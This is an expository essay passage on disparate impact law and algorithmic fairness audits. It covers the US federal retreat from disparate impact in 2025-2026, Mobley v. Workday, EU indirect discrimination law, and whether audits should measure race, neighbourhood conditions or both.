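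The Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for effects pushes employers to discriminate. Almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears lawsuits will watch its racial totals and adjust its decisions to fit them. The people it then passes over are individuals who have done nothing wrong. In the OLC's view, a disparity should matter only as a way to uncover probable intent, and three limits should apply:

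- The employer has to show only that its practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose.
- The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- That person must also identify an alternative that works equally well and has less disparate impact.

The strength of this pressure depends on how easily an employer can defend a good test. An employer that can cheaply show that its test predicts performance has little reason to use quotas, but one facing an expensive study might prefer to adjust the numbers. Courts could reduce this pressure by making the defence cheaper. The OLC's standard goes further and would protect nearly any predictive model. Kassam and Marino cite Jason Bent's related worry that an algorithm's ability to predict something may itself serve as a defence.

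The OLC's position also creates a problem for an employer that is shown an equally good model with a smaller racial gap. The OLC would treat refusing the model as a sign of intentional discrimination. But if the employer adopts the model to reduce the gap, it makes a neutral change for a racial purpose, and the OLC calls that intentional discrimination too. The employer could avoid this by adopting the model for another reason, such as to prevent a lawsuit, but the threat of lawsuits is the pressure the OLC objects to.

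### US federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump issued an order against enforcing disparate impact. Following that order, the EEOC told investigators in September to close all pending disparate impact charges, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025). In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, such as hospitals and universities.

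Other departments followed in 2026. The Transportation Department changed its rules in June (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026). The Labor Department's change took effect on 2 July (National Law Review, *Title VI Shift*, 2026), and the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule later that month (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar rule from the health department. The Federal Trade Commission also abandoned disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

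These changes matter most under Title VI. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce Title VI rules on disparate impact, so when an agency drops the rule, nobody can enforce it. Under Title VII, workers can still sue their employers because Congress wrote the disparate impact test into the statute. An agency can't repeal that test, as the National Law Review notes. The OLC's opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts.

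Employers also have less legal protection for correcting a gap voluntarily since the EEOC voted in June 2026 to rescind its 1979 guidelines. These described when an employer whose own analysis had found an adverse impact could respond with measures that took account of race or sex. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers that relied on the guidelines in good faith had a possible defence in court. An employer that audits its software may therefore find a gap that workers can sue over but that is now legally riskier to correct.

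In October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for eliminating or narrowing three protections in Regulation B, the main rule on credit discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

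### California, Workday and the European Union

Federal policy now gives employers fewer reasons to audit their software for bias, but states can keep their own rules. California's regulators say the state's existing discrimination law applies fully to automated decision systems, and its legislators are considering further testing requirements (PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026)). State regulations that took effect in October 2025 give employers a reason to audit, because a court can consider whether an employer tested its software for bias, how well it did so and how it responded to the results.

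The best-known lawsuit over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023 in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports the accusation that the software blocked an applicant before employers could consider him. In July 2024, the judge dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, but let the disparate impact claims continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim. These rulings show how much a case about software can depend on disparate impact, but they don't establish that the software is biased.

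EU law prohibits "indirect discrimination", which resembles disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. "Necessary" is a stricter test than the OLC's "rational".

The EU also permits some "positive action" for disadvantaged groups, within limits that would probably rule out automatically applying different thresholds to men and women in hiring. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let the employer choose the man for reasons specific to him. Software that applies a lower cut-off to every woman does not allow for such individual assessment.

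### Whether correction entrenches the categories

Some critics oppose corrections because they want people to stop sorting one another by race. A lender that uses separate thresholds has to assign every applicant a race, and gives applicants a reason to claim one. It may also create new evidence for a stereotype. In the loan example, about 17 percent of Black borrowers and 13 percent of white borrowers default under a single threshold, compared with 22 and 10 percent under separate thresholds. Loan officers who see only the defaults may conclude that Black borrowers are unreliable, even though the gap grew because the lender chose to accept riskier Black applicants.

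Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, explain the dispute with two legal principles. Anti-classification bars decision-makers from using race or sex, while anti-subordination requires them to dismantle social hierarchies, using race or sex if necessary. Keswani and Celis favour the second, because ignoring race leaves existing inequalities in place and can make them look legitimate. They criticise many technical corrections on the same grounds. For example, a police force could equalise the error rates of software that predicts crime, then cite the software's fairness to defend a practice that still harms Black neighbourhoods.

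A sceptic about race can accept corrections without accepting that races exist, just as a court could compensate people accused of witchcraft without believing in witches. On Sally Haslanger's account, subordination is part of what makes a group a race, so a correction that reduced subordination would weaken the category, even if the lender had to use the category to make the correction. But separate thresholds could fail to reduce subordination if they left borrowers with damaged credit.

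The objection is much weaker against a model search, which holds all applicants to the same standard and needs labels only for a sample. Concern about entrenchment is a reason to prefer that method, but not to leave the gap uncorrected, because a large gap also leads people to associate race with success or failure.

### Auditing social conditions

Other critics, including Ting-An Lin and Po-Hsuan Cameron Chen, think that adjusting a model is not enough. In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022), they argue that AI bias is a form of structural injustice, which arises when software interacts with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse. Using health care as their example, they conclude that everyone who takes part in the unjust structure shares responsibility for reforming it.

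Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, propose a way to measure such structures. They define a "social determinant" as something that describes a place, institution or policy instead of a person, and that varies largely because of social forces such as public investment. School funding in a ZIP code qualifies, but the ZIP code itself doesn't, because it is only an administrative label and can't be improved. An auditor could supplement comparisons by race or sex with a check for "Social Determinant Parity", which compares the software's results across areas with different levels of deprivation, and could track how the gaps change over time.

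The median income of African American women in California was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. A single figure for the group would hide that range, though the differences arise partly because the deprivation index includes measures of income.

The health example avoids this circularity. Tang and colleagues examined about 54,000 breast-screening records from one US health system. On average, White women in its poorer areas had their first screening over three years later than White women in its richer areas, although the same guideline applied to both groups. An audit by race and sex would miss this gap because all these patients are White women. The researchers then simulated 10,000 screenings in the poorer areas. Using the richer areas' ages at first screening raised early detections from about 1,367 to 1,461. The simulation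 estimates how much earlier screening might help, but it doesn't identify which change in local conditions would lead to earlier screening.

Tang and colleagues use a mathematical model of college admissions with a rich and a poor region, where minority applicants are concentrated in the poor one. They show that a racial quota can require higher scores from majority applicants in the poor region than from minority applicants in the rich one.

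| | Applicants | Admitted with one cut-off of 80 | Admitted with 100 places reserved for minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, poor region | 300 | 30 | 60 (cut-off 70) |
| Minority, rich region | 100 | 30 | 40 (cut-off 70) |
| Majority, poor region | 200 | 20 | 12 (cut-off 85) |
| Majority, rich region | 800 | 240 | 208 (cut-off 85) |

The quota doubles admissions of minority applicants from the poor region, but majority applicants who went to the same underfunded schools lose 8 of their 20 places. Tang and colleagues add that this harm is easier to avoid when the regions are more unequal, but their theorem shows only that the harm must occur when the regions are similar enough, not that it disappears when they differ a lot.

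### Whether measuring conditions would detect racial discrimination

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for loans in a deprived area, and the same numbers apply in a wealthy one. In each area, the lender approves 50 of the Black applicants and 70 of the white ones. It satisfies Social Determinant Parity perfectly because it approves 120 of 200 applicants in each area, yet its approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for white applicants. An auditor who recorded applicants' living conditions but not their race would miss this disparity.

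Tang and colleagues' admissions model can't address such a case, because they assume that race makes no difference to applicants' preparation once region is known. They acknowledge that this leaves out discrimination within a region or a school. The assumption makes the mathematics manageable, but an auditor can't adopt it, because audits are often meant to find out whether people in the same area fare differently because of race.

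Basing a correction on people's circumstances instead of their race can also weaken it. When California banned racial preferences in public university admissions, the University of California began guaranteeing places to the top 4 percent of students in each area. Keswani and Celis cite a study by Zachary Bleemer suggesting that the ban and the guarantee together reduced degree completion and later wages among under-represented minorities. They also cite simulations in which preferences based on socioeconomic status raised minority representation less than preferences based on race.

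An audit of neighbourhood conditions alone would miss a recruiter who rejects Lakisha and calls Emily when both live on the same street, even if, as a thick constructivist might say, it already measures part of race. Auditors can avoid choosing between race and local conditions by reporting results for each combination of the two. In the loan example, this would show the 20-point gap within each area. In the screening example, it would show the delay among white women in poorer areas, whom a comparison by race alone would count in the advantaged group.
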